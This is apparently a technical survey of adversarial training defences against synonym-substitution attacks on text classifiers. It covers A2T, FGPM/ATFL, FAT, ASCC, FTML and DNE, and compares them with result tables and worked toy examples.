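| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

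Training cut A2T's own success rate by 37% to 71%. Even before training, A2T succeeded less often than TextFooler on all four datasets because it has strict rules on similarity and the number of changed words.

The protection carried over to other attacks mainly on IMDB, where the success rates of TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO fell by 14 to 27 points. Two of these attacks take their words from WordNet and HowNet, so the protection extended beyond A2T's own word list. On the other three datasets, success rates fell by more than five points in only three of the twelve pairings of attack and dataset. TextFooler still fooled the trained model on more than 90% of texts from MR and SNLI, and on Yelp it succeeded slightly more often than before adversarial training. RoBERTa followed much the same pattern. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate against it fell from 95.2% to 82.4% and PSO's from 34.8%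 to 12.9%.

PSO's success rate on IMDB fell from 43.8% to 16.5%, which looks like the best case of transfer, but the query limit probably explains part of the drop. PSO averaged 62,346 queries per Yelp review when it could search HowNet's substitutes without a limit, and here it had to stop at 5,000. Zang and colleagues, using their original version of the attack, had reported 98.7% success against BERT on IMDB. A2T training may have made the search slower without removing most of the variants that fool the model. On MR's short sentences, where a full PSO search averaged 2,039 queries, success fell by only eight points.

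Yoo and Qi varied the target number of adversarial examples per epoch from none to 100% of the IMDB training set. A 20% target gave the most robust model, though the differences were small. One likely reason higher targets didn't help is that A2T keeps only successful attacks. At the 12.7% attack success rate against the final model, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield about 2,500 examples, so by the end of training a target above 20% would make no difference.

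They also compared A2T with two ordinary ways of adding training data. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA corrupts a text and has a language model reconstruct it. On IMDB, back-translation cut A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1% and SSMBA cut it to 29.5%, compared with 12.7% for A2T training. Against A2T-MLM on the same dataset, the success rate was slightly lower after SSMBA (59.6%) than after A2T training (61.7%), although SSMBA never attacks the model.

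### Why stored attack examples are an easy test

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

The two figures differ because the stored examples exploit the ordinary model's mistakes, while a fresh attack searches for the new model's own.

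Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that an undefended model can score well on stored adversarial examples. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3.5% on 488 test reviews. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The second model correctly classified 76.6% of the stored examples from the first attack, but its accuracy was only 1.6% when TextFooler attacked it directly. With PWWS, accuracy was 69.9% on stored examples and 25.6% under a fresh attack.

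So a large part of the 94% probably arises simply because A2T training produced a different model. Shorter texts gave lower scores even on this easy test. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 57.6% of the stored TextFooler examples from MR and 42.0% of those from SNLI.

### Substitutes from a language model

A2T-MLM keeps the same search but takes 20 substitutes per word from BERT's masked-word predictions instead of from counter-fitted vectors. Success rates against BERT, before and after training on A2T-MLM examples, were:

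| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 34.5 | 20.9 → 18.9 | 25.4 → 21.0 | 53.3 → 47.2 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 → 48.3 | 37.7 → 24.7 | 47.1 → 27.9 | 77.9 → 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 88.2 | 91.6 → 89.0 | 55.9 → 67.7 | 97.5 → 94.1 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 52.4 | 52.6 → 43.8 | 37.8 → 31.3 | 76.7 → 60.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 87.1 | 82.1 → 81.3 | 67.9 → 72.2 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 29.9 | 81.6 → 75.4 | 40.3 → 34.4 | 92.1 → 89.7 |

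This training helped most against A2T-MLM and gave some protection against BAE, which also draws its words from BERT. It generally either failed to lower TextFooler's success rate or raised it, by almost 12 points on Yelp. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.2% to 72.9%, a bigger drop than A2T training achieved.

The variant also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts, while A2T mostly raised it a little. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on and on a second dataset for the same task. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI, but taken from a wider range of writing.

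| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 94.0% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.1% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| MR | MR | 85.4% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| MR | Yelp | 90.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.3% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.3% | 90.2% | 87.9% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 73.3% | 73.8% | 70.9% |

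A2T improved clean accuracy in six of eight cases across BERT and RoBERTa, by at most about half a point. Both exceptions were on SNLI. It also improved cross-domain accuracy in six of eight cases. A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by up to three points.

Yoo and Qi attribute this to the masked language model, which often suggests words that change the meaning. If the classifier then correctly changes its prediction, A2T-MLM can count this as a successful attack, and the classifier trains on that text with the wrong label. Yoo and Qi suspect this is also why A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa than BERT on IMDB (81.5% vs. 76.6%), since RoBERTa, the better model, would detect more of the changes in meaning.

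Yoo and Qi found that A2T training moved BERT's internal representations of original and attacked texts closer together under all six attacks. They also scored how well LIME, a tool that estimates which words drove a prediction, picks out words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. A2T training improved this score slightly. On IMDB it rose from 7.8 to 10.7.

### An independent test of A2T

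Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, ran A2T on BERT-small and got much weaker results. The table shows attack success rates on IMDB by training method.

| Attack | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.5% | 51.1% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| TextFooler | 80.6% | 86.5% | 65.3% | 45.9% |
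| BAE | 68.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| PSO | 46.4% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 42.8% |

A2T training cut A2T's own success rate by only eight points, compared with 30 in Yoo and Qi's experiment, and it raised TextFooler's. A2T-MLM, the weaker variant in most of the BERT results above, protected the model better here. Back-translation, which doesn't use attacks, did better still against every attack except PSO. On MR, however, the three methods were about equal when averaged over the four attacks.

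Altinisik and colleagues also found that A2T training lowered accuracy on IMDB from 93.5% to 92.6%, and the same model's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 91.2% to 90.0%. A model trained on MR lost 3.4 points on Yelp. The smaller model may explain some of the disagreement with Yoo and Qi, but the disagreement is large enough that A2T's gain on IMDB may not carry over to a new model.

A2T was not especially fast in their experiments either. Four epochs of fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes with ordinary training, 210 with back-translation and 1,600 with A2T, about 20 times as long as ordinary training. That is much less than the 58 times that Ivgi and Berant measured for online TextFooler, though the two groups used different models and schedules.

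### FGPM: choosing the substitute by gradient too

A2T uses the gradient to decide which word to change, but it still runs the classifier on each substitute. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, removed that cost as well. Their attack, FGPM, estimates the effect of a substitution by comparing the change in the word's embedding with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If w is the embedding of the original word, ŵ the embedding of a substitute and ∇J the loss gradient at w, the score is

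(ŵ − w) · ∇J.

The first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise is the length of the gradient times the distance the word moves in the gradient's direction.

For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Let "terrible" be at (1.0, 2.0), with a gradient of (0.6, −0.8).

| Substitute | Embedding | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horrific" | (1.3, 1.9) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |
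| "dreadful" | (1.1, 1.6) | (0.1, −0.4) | 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38 |
| "awful" | (0.8, 2.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.12 − 0.32 = −0.44 |

FGPM would choose "dreadful". The word "awful" lies farthest from "terrible", but swapping it in should lower the loss and make the classifier more confident in the right answer. FGPM finds the best substitute for every other word in the same way, then makes the swap with the highest score in the whole text. If the best substitute for "plot" scored 0.15, the attack would change "terrible" first. FGPM then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifier gives a wrong answer, changing at most 25% of the words.

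Each FGPM step needs one gradient calculation, whereas a plain greedy search needs a classifier run for every substitute of every word. But the gradient describes only tiny changes to the embedding, and swapping a word makes a larger change, so FGPM's estimate can be wrong. A2T avoids that error by testing its substitutes.

The estimate worked well on small networks. On 200 AG News articles, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 31.0% under FGPM, 30.0% under PWWS, 35.0% under a plain greedy search and 26.5% under an improved genetic attack. On the harder task of sorting Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics, the LSTM's accuracy was 17.0% under FGPM and 5.5% under the genetic attack.

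FGPM took 29 seconds to generate 200 examples against the AG News LSTM, while the greedy search took 643 seconds and the genetic attack about 13 hours. At those speeds, attacking all 120,000 AG News training texts once would take about five hours with FGPM and four and a half days with the greedy search. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, FGPM was nearly 20 times faster than the greedy search.

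### ATFL: training with FGPM and logit pairing

This speed allowed Wang and colleagues to generate an FGPM example for every training text against the model's current parameters. Their training scheme, ATFL, minimises

½ J(x) + ½ J(x_adv) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x_adv)‖,

where J is the ordinary loss, x_adv is the attacked version of the text x, and F gives the model's logits, the raw scores for each category before the model converts them to probabilities. The third term is called logit pairing. It penalises the model for scoring a text and its attacked version differently, even if it labels both correctly.

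Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this loss separately on AG News. The table shows accuracy on 200 test texts under the improved genetic attack, the strongest attack on their undefended models.

| Training | CNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.0% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Logit pairing, no loss on attacked texts | 29.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| Loss on attacked texts, no logit pairing | 75.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
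| Both (ATFL) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from training on fresh examples with their correct labels. Logit pairing alone gave no improvement. Combining it with the labelled examples added another 13 points for the CNN but only 1.5 for the bidirectional LSTM, which is well within the sampling error for 200 texts.

ATFL reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On the full AG News test set, the CNN's clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.8% and the LSTM's from 92.6% to 92.0%. On Yahoo! Answers, the LSTM lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 5.5% to 67.5%. On DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the LSTM's accuracy under that attack rose from 38.5% to 98.0%.

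These gains are far larger than any A2T achieved, but the conditions were easier in two ways. First, the networks were small and had one fixed vector per word, and Meng and colleagues describe the method as limited to models of that kind. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so a word and its synonym don't always have single vectors to subtract. Second, FGPM trains the model on a word list of neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted space, but an attacker may use other words.

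*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) criticises defences that assume the attacker's synonyms are known in advance, and names ATFL among the methods that need a synonym list. Yang and He had earlier helped invent FGPM.

### Other ways to save computation

Yang, Liu and He's alternative, FAT, perturbs the embeddings directly and ignores synonyms. The usual way to find a damaging perturbation is to take several small gradient steps, each with its own backward pass. They reported that this takes about two hours per epoch for BERT on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews. But when they compared one large step with several small ones, the two perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of their dimensions. FAT therefore takes a single step, which requires two backward passes per text per epoch, including the one that updates the model, compared with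 eleven for a ten-step method.

The perturbations for the same text in consecutive epochs agreed in sign in 77% to 97% of dimensions, so FAT starts each new perturbation in the direction of the last one. A faster version reuses a stored perturbation for several epochs. In experiments with BERT, FAT resisted word-level and character-level attacks better than the defences it was compared with.

Altinisik and colleagues got very different results when they perturbed embeddings, using three gradient steps and a tight limit on the size of the perturbation. Training took only twice as long as usual, and clean accuracy on IMDB rose from 93.5% to 93.8%, but TextFooler's success rate also rose, from 80.6% to 94.7%. The tight limit may explain the attack's higher success rate. Yang, Liu and He built on a method that removes the limit on the perturbation's size, so that training covers larger changes.

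Si and colleagues used mixup to create more training data from existing attack examples. Mixup averages BERT's internal representations of two training texts, original or attacked, using random weights that sum to 1. It averages their labels with the same weights, so each pair can produce many new training points without another attack. They tested the method with fresh attacks on 488 IMDB reviews. Adding ready-made PWWS examples to BERT's training data barely changed its accuracy under PWWS, from 24.2% to 25.8%, while adding mixup as well raised it to 60.9%. In the same comparison with TextFooler, accuracy was 1.6% without attack examples, 3.1% with them and 17.4% with mixup as well.

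Those results are for the better of two versions of mixup. The other left BERT with only 4.5% accuracy under TextFooler. Mixup averages representations of unrelated texts, so most of the points it adds don't correspond to any sentence an attacker could write. FAT's perturbations have the same weakness because they aren't restricted to words that could replace the original ones.

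## How does ASCC train against the worst mixture of synonyms?

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Luu and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which looks for the mixture of synonyms that most misleads the current model and trains the model on that mixture. Like FAT, ASCC uses gradients to move embeddings, but it keeps each one within the region spanned by the word and its synonyms.

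### Ball, box and hull

A word and its synonyms are separate points in the embedding space. To use gradients, a defender has to replace these points with a continuous region that contains them, and the choice of region determines which inputs the model trains on.

Norm-bounded methods such as FreeLB use a ball, which contains every point within some distance of the original word's embedding. The ball extends equally far in all directions, but synonyms lie in only a few. A small ball leaves out the more distant synonyms, and one large enough to include them also includes a lot of space with no synonyms in it.

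Jia and colleagues used a box in which each coordinate of the embedding can take any value between the lowest and highest found among the candidates. The box contains every candidate, but it also contains points that combine one synonym's first coordinate with another's second.

The convex hull contains only the weighted averages of the candidates' embeddings, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. With three candidates in two dimensions, it is a triangle. Take the toy embeddings from the FGPM example, with "terrible" at (1.0, 2.0), "horrific" at (1.3, 1.9) and "dreadful" at (1.1, 1.6):

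| Region | Extent | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around "terrible" that just reaches "dreadful" | radius 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Box | 0.3 wide, 0.4 high | 0.12 |
| Hull | triangle with the three words as corners | 0.055 |

The box's corner at (1.3, 1.6) has the first coordinate of "horrific" and the second of "dreadful", and it lies well outside the triangle. When Dong and colleagues compared the regions in two dimensions, the hull covered 29.2% of the box's area and 8.4% of the ball's. The difference is probably greater in a 300-dimensional embedding space, because the hull of nine candidates has at most eight dimensions while the box can extend in all 300.

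The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the candidates. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it must include every weighted average of its points. Any smaller region containing the candidates would have gaps or dents that could obstruct a search that moves in small steps.

A loose box makes it harder to certify a model's accuracy. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trainable layer that reshapes the word vectors before the method draws a box around them, so that training can make each hull look more like a box. Without this layer, they could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy on their IMDB development set. The full method reached 74.2% on test reviews. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead starts from a tighter shape,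 a simplex that covers the altered versions of a whole sentence.

Even the hull consists almost entirely of points that no text can produce, since only the three corners of the triangle above are words. The model can process the midpoint between "terrible" and "dreadful", at (1.05, 1.8), but an attacker cannot produce it with any word.

### Searching the hull by gradient

At each position in the text, ASCC replaces the word's embedding with a mixture

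v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ,

where v₁ to vₘ are the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The search has to find the weights that do the most damage. Adjusting the weights directly would be awkward, because a gradient step could make one negative or move the total away from 1, and the search would have to project the result back into the hull after each step.

ASCC avoids this by giving each candidate a free variable a, which can be any real number, and computing the weights with a softmax:

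wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₘ)).

The softmax turns the variables (0, 0, 0) into three equal weights, and (2.89, 0, 0) into weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Every setting of the variables gives a point in the hull, so the search can use gradient ascent without a projection step. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the mixture can come very close to a real word but never reach it.

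If g is the gradient of the loss at the current mixture, the gradient for each free variable is

wⱼ (vⱼ − v̂) · g.

This resembles FGPM's score, except that it measures the change from the current mixture rather than from the original word. A candidate gains weight if it lies farther than the mixture does in the direction in which the loss rises. Suppose the search starts with equal weights, so the mixture is at (1.13, 1.83), and that g is (0.6, −0.8) as before. One step of size 10 gives:

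| Candidate | (v − v̂) · g | Gradient for its variable | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | −0.213 | −0.071 | 0.14 |
| "horrific" | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.34 |
| "dreadful" | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.51 |

A single backward pass computes these gradients for every word in the text, so each step can shift all the words together. Unlike most greedy attacks, ASCC doesn't limit how many words it can change, so the model learns to withstand many changes at once.

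Yang, Wang and He (2022) compared training times in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. On IMDB, an epoch of LSTM training took 1 minute with ordinary training, 6 minutes with ASCC and 22 minutes with ATFL, which uses FGPM. On the 1.4 million training texts of Yahoo! Answers, the times were 13, 125 and 573 minutes. ASCC was several times faster than ATFL but took roughly six to ten times as long as ordinary training.

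### Why the search needs a penalty

If the loss were a linear function of the embedding, its highest value in the triangle would always be at a corner, and the worst mixture would be a real word. Neural networks are not linear, so the loss can peak inside the triangle. Without a further constraint, the search would then train the model on blends that no attacker can use.

ASCC discourages blends by subtracting a multiple of the weights' entropy from the loss. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread:

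H(w) = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₘ ln wₘ).

The entropy of the weights is zero when one candidate has all the weight and highest when all the weights are equal. For three equal weights it is ln 3, or 1.10, and for weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 0.39. The search maximises the loss minus α times the entropy at every position, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the equal mixture and 1.6 at the mixture with 0.9 of its weight on "dreadful".

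| Penalty strength | Equal weights | 0.9 on "dreadful" | Search prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Equal weights |
| α = 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.55 = 1.45 | 1.6 − 0.20 = 1.40 | Equal weights |
| α = 1 | 2.0 − 1.10 = 0.90 | 1.6 − 0.39 = 1.21 | 0.9 on "dreadful" |

The preferred mixture changes at an α of about 0.57. The equal mixture is at least 0.18 away from each of the three words, while the other mixture is only 0.035 from "dreadful", so with the latter the model trains on something very close to a real substitution.

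When the weights are exactly equal, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the loss alone determines the first step. Once one candidate is ahead, the penalty widens its lead. After the step in the earlier example, the penalty pushes "dreadful" up and the other two words down, including "horrific", which the loss had just favoured slightly.

In theory, training against the worst point in the hull would need no penalty, because the hull includes the real words and a model that withstood the worst mixture would withstand them too. But gradient ascent can settle on a nearby peak and miss a worse point elsewhere. If it keeps settling on blends, the model can learn to handle those and stay vulnerable to the real words.

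The ablation in the 2021 paper supports this explanation. A CNN trained with ASCC on IMDB had 61.6% accuracy under PWWS without the entropy penalty and 75.7% with it. Training on unpenalised mixtures already gave most of the protection, since an undefended CNN has almost none, but the penalty added a large gain of 14 points.

### The training loss

Once the search has found a mixture for each word, the model trains on

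−log p(y | x) + β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂) ),

where x is the original text, x̂ is the same text with mixed embeddings, and β sets the balance. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on the mixture depart from those on the original. If the model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative and the mixture lowers that to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities stay the same, it is zero.

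ATFL's logit pairing has a similar purpose, but ATFL also trains on the attacked text with its correct label. ASCC's loss uses the label only for the original text, and the divergence term trains the model to make the same prediction on the mixture as on the original. This teaches the correct label for the mixture only if the model classifies the original correctly, which the first term encourages.

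Training changes the word vectors as well as the rest of the network. When a defence trains on a finished attack example, only the vectors of the words in that example receive a gradient. An ASCC mixture depends on every candidate's vector, and the gradient for each vector is the candidate's weight times g. One training text can therefore adjust the vectors of all the synonyms of all its words, including synonyms that never occur in the training data. The entropy penalty makes these updates uneven. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the vector of the highest-weighted word moves 18 times as far as either of the others.

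### How much robustness ASCC gave

Dong and colleagues tested an LSTM on IMDB with the genetic attack and PWWS. Accuracy under attack was:

| Training | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Boxes (Jia and colleagues) | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The box method and ASCC use very different regions, and they also train differently. The box method minimises a bound that holds for every point in the box, so it can be used to prove robustness. Jia and colleagues suspected that this bound becomes loose in an LSTM, where slack can grow at each step through the text. ASCC trains on a single high-loss point that it finds by search, so it does not prove robustness.

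A test by Yang and colleagues suggests that the network matters as much as the region. They retrained both defences, together with ATFL, and attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset:

| Model and training | IMDB clean | IMDB PWWS | IMDB genetic | Yahoo! clean | Yahoo! PWWS | Yahoo! genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 74.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| LSTM, boxes | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
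| LSTM, ATFL | 85.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
| LSTM, ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 70.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
| CNN, ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| CNN, boxes | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| CNN, ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| CNN, ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 58.4% | 59.6% |

ASCC's scores for the LSTM on IMDB were only two or three points below the original ones, so its gain held up when a different group tested it. ASCC was still more robust than the box-trained model with the LSTM, but it was slightly less robust with the CNN on IMDB, where it still had better clean accuracy. ASCC lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by about five points on IMDB and four on Yahoo! Answers, while ATFL lowered it by about one point or less. On Yahoo! Answers, ATFL was also more robust than ASCC with the CNN.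 With the LSTM, the two tied under PWWS and ASCC was 1.5 points ahead under the genetic attack.

Dong and colleagues also found that ASCC beat earlier defences on SNLI. There was less room for improvement on this task because Jia and colleagues' box-trained model, which adds up the word vectors, already had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 79% on unaltered pairs. A better defence could add no more than about four points without also raising clean accuracy.

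In all these tests, the defender knew the attacker's synonyms. Dong and colleagues used the same substitution sets for training and for the attacks, and Yang and colleagues gave both sides the same lists of counter-fitted neighbours. This helps explain why ASCC has similar accuracy under very different search methods. The LSTM trained with ASCC had 74.2% accuracy under PWWS, 76.8% under the genetic attack and 75.5% under PSO. ASCC's training gives no direct protection against words outside the hull, which can include words that aren't on the list.

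*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares ASCC with a method that adds a penalty to the training loss to limit how much each output of a network layer can change for a given change in the layer's input. Their LSTM had 76.8% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, compared with 74.2% for ASCC, and lost no clean accuracy. Their ASCC figures are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they are not a further test of ASCC.

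*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalizes how quickly that sensitivity changes. It reports 88.0% accuracy under PWWS for an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 61.7% for ASCC, but the 88.0% covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model's clean accuracy was 66.4%, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about 58%, which is below ASCC's. The same conversion on IMDB gives about 76%, two points above ASCC.

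### Robust word vectors

ASCC also trains the word vectors, and most of its protection evidently lies in them. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from a model trained with ASCC, put them into a new LSTM and trained it in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under attack on IMDB was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. If training has moved "terrible", "horrific" and "dreadful" close together, swapping one for another hardly changes the input to the rest of the network.

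Yang and colleagues went further and trained the vectors without any attack. Their method, FTML, adds a loss for each word w in the text:

(average distance from w to its synonyms) − (average distance from w to random other words, each capped at M) + M.

Minimising this loss pulls synonyms together and pushes unrelated words apart until they are M away from each other. Training needs no search, so an LSTM epoch on IMDB took about 1 minute, the same as ordinary training. The LSTM's accuracy was 87.2% on clean text, 79.0% under PWWS and 79.2% under the genetic attack. Both accuracies under attack were higher than ASCC's in the same test.

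They also moved FTML's vectors between networks, freezing them during ordinary training. Accuracy on IMDB was:

| New model | Word vectors | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Standard GloVe | 89.4% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| LSTM | Trained in a CNN | 87.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CNN | Standard GloVe | 89.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| CNN | Trained in an LSTM | 87.0% | 79.2% | 79.6% |

The vectors worked as well in a different type of network as in the one that produced them. A developer could therefore do robust training once and reuse the vectors, as long as the synonym list stays the same.

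Pulling synonyms together has a limit, because many words have several meanings. Jia and colleagues considered giving every group of linked neighbours a single shared vector, which would make substitutions within the group harmless. But the links formed long chains, and 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have ended up in one group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so its shared vector would have been of little use to a sentiment classifier.

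FTML avoids this collapse by pushing unrelated words apart. Clean accuracy was lowest when Yang and colleagues set M to zero, which removes the push. With the push, a word can be at different distances from different groups of its synonyms. After training, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 from the words in one group, 3.85 from those in a second, related group and 6.69 from those in an unrelated group.

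FTML needs an extra step for BERT, which splits rarer words into pieces and so has no single vector to pull for each of them. Yang and colleagues added whole words to BERT's vocabulary, starting each one at the average of its pieces' vectors. BERT trained with FTML reached 64.7% accuracy under the PWWS attack when the vocabulary covered the 30,000 most frequent words in IMDB, and 81.2% when it covered 50,000. The larger vocabulary had 59,734 entries, about twice the original number, and barely changed accuracy on unaltered reviews.

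Word vectors trained for robustness also help the box method. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, combined them with the box method's training and raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. They report that the gain extended to substitutions not seen in training.

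## How does DNE defend by sampling among synonyms?

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains a classifier on random mixtures of each word and its synonyms, after moving each mixture a few steps in the direction that most increases the model's loss. To classify a new text, it averages predictions over another set of random mixtures. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues introduced the method in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) and published a revised version with new results in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2021). Like ASCC, DNE stays inside a convex hull of synonym vectors, but it samples at random in both training and use.

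### Drawing the weights

A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of positive weights that add up to 1. It has one concentration parameter, α, for each candidate word. A program can draw the weights by sampling a number for each candidate from a gamma distribution with that α, then dividing each number by their total. A candidate's average weight is its α divided by the sum of the α's, so equal α's favour no word in the long run. The size of the α's determines how unevenly a single draw spreads the weight.

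The FGPM example used "terrible" at (1.0, 2.0) and its three synonyms, "horrific" at (1.3, 1.9), "dreadful" at (1.1, 1.6) and "awful" at (0.8, 2.4). For the same four words, the table gives an illustrative draw of the weights at three values of α, along with the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 0.25.

| α for every word | "terrible" | "horrific" | "dreadful" | "awful" | Mixture | Standard deviation |
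|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | (1.10, 1.62) | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 | (1.03, 2.12) | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.30 | (1.05, 2.02) | 0.07 |

With α = 0.1, most draws land close to a single word, so the model trains on something like a real substitution. With α = 10, draws land near the plain average of the four vectors. At α = 1, all mixtures are equally likely. DNE draws a separate set of weights for every word in the text, so the model sees a new version of every sentence on each pass over the training data.

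### Why training includes synonyms of synonyms

Suppose an attacker has replaced "terrible" with "dreadful". The model receives only the altered text, so at test time it samples from the hull of "dreadful" and its synonyms. Some of those synonyms may not be listed for "terrible". If training had covered only the hull around "terrible", the model would have to classify mixtures unlike any it had trained on.

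DNE therefore trains on a larger hull that also includes each synonym's own synonyms, called two-hop neighbours. This hull contains the whole region around any word the attacker can insert.

Two-hop neighbours are less reliable synonyms, so Zhou and colleagues gave each of them at most half the average weight of a direct synonym. In the 2021 version, α was 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for two-hop neighbours. If a word has many two-hop neighbours, they can still get more than half the total weight. For example, with eight synonyms and twenty two-hop neighbours, the neighbours get 53% of the weight on average.

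A test on IMDB validation reviews shows the effect of these settings:

| α for direct synonyms | Average weight of a two-hop neighbour, relative to a synonym | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 86.2% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 84.8% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 85.1% | 80.4% | 77.8% |
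| 1.0 | 50% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 78.2% |

Putting more weight on two-hop neighbours always improved accuracy under the genetic attack, but raising that weight to 50% reduced clean accuracy. From the second row to the last, accuracy rose 2.8 points under the genetic attack and fell 4.6 points on unaltered reviews.

### Moving the mixture towards the model's mistakes

DNE starts from the random mixture, takes the logarithm of each weight η, and updates these log-weights by gradient steps. As in ASCC, a softmax keeps the mixture inside the hull.

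Both versions of the paper print the step as

η ← η − ε ‖∂ log p / ∂η‖₂,

where p is the probability of the true label and ε is the step size. Taken literally, this rule does nothing. The norm is a single number, so the rule subtracts the same amount from every log-weight, and the softmax returns the weights it started with. Zhou and colleagues describe the step as one that increases the model's error, so they presumably intended the gradient itself:

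η ← η − ε ∂ log p / ∂η,

perhaps with the gradient scaled to a fixed length.

This version lowers the probability of the true label. The next table shows one step of size 10 applied to the α = 1 draw above, with the same loss gradient as the earlier examples, (0.6, −0.8).

| Candidate | Starting weight | Effect of its log-weight on the loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
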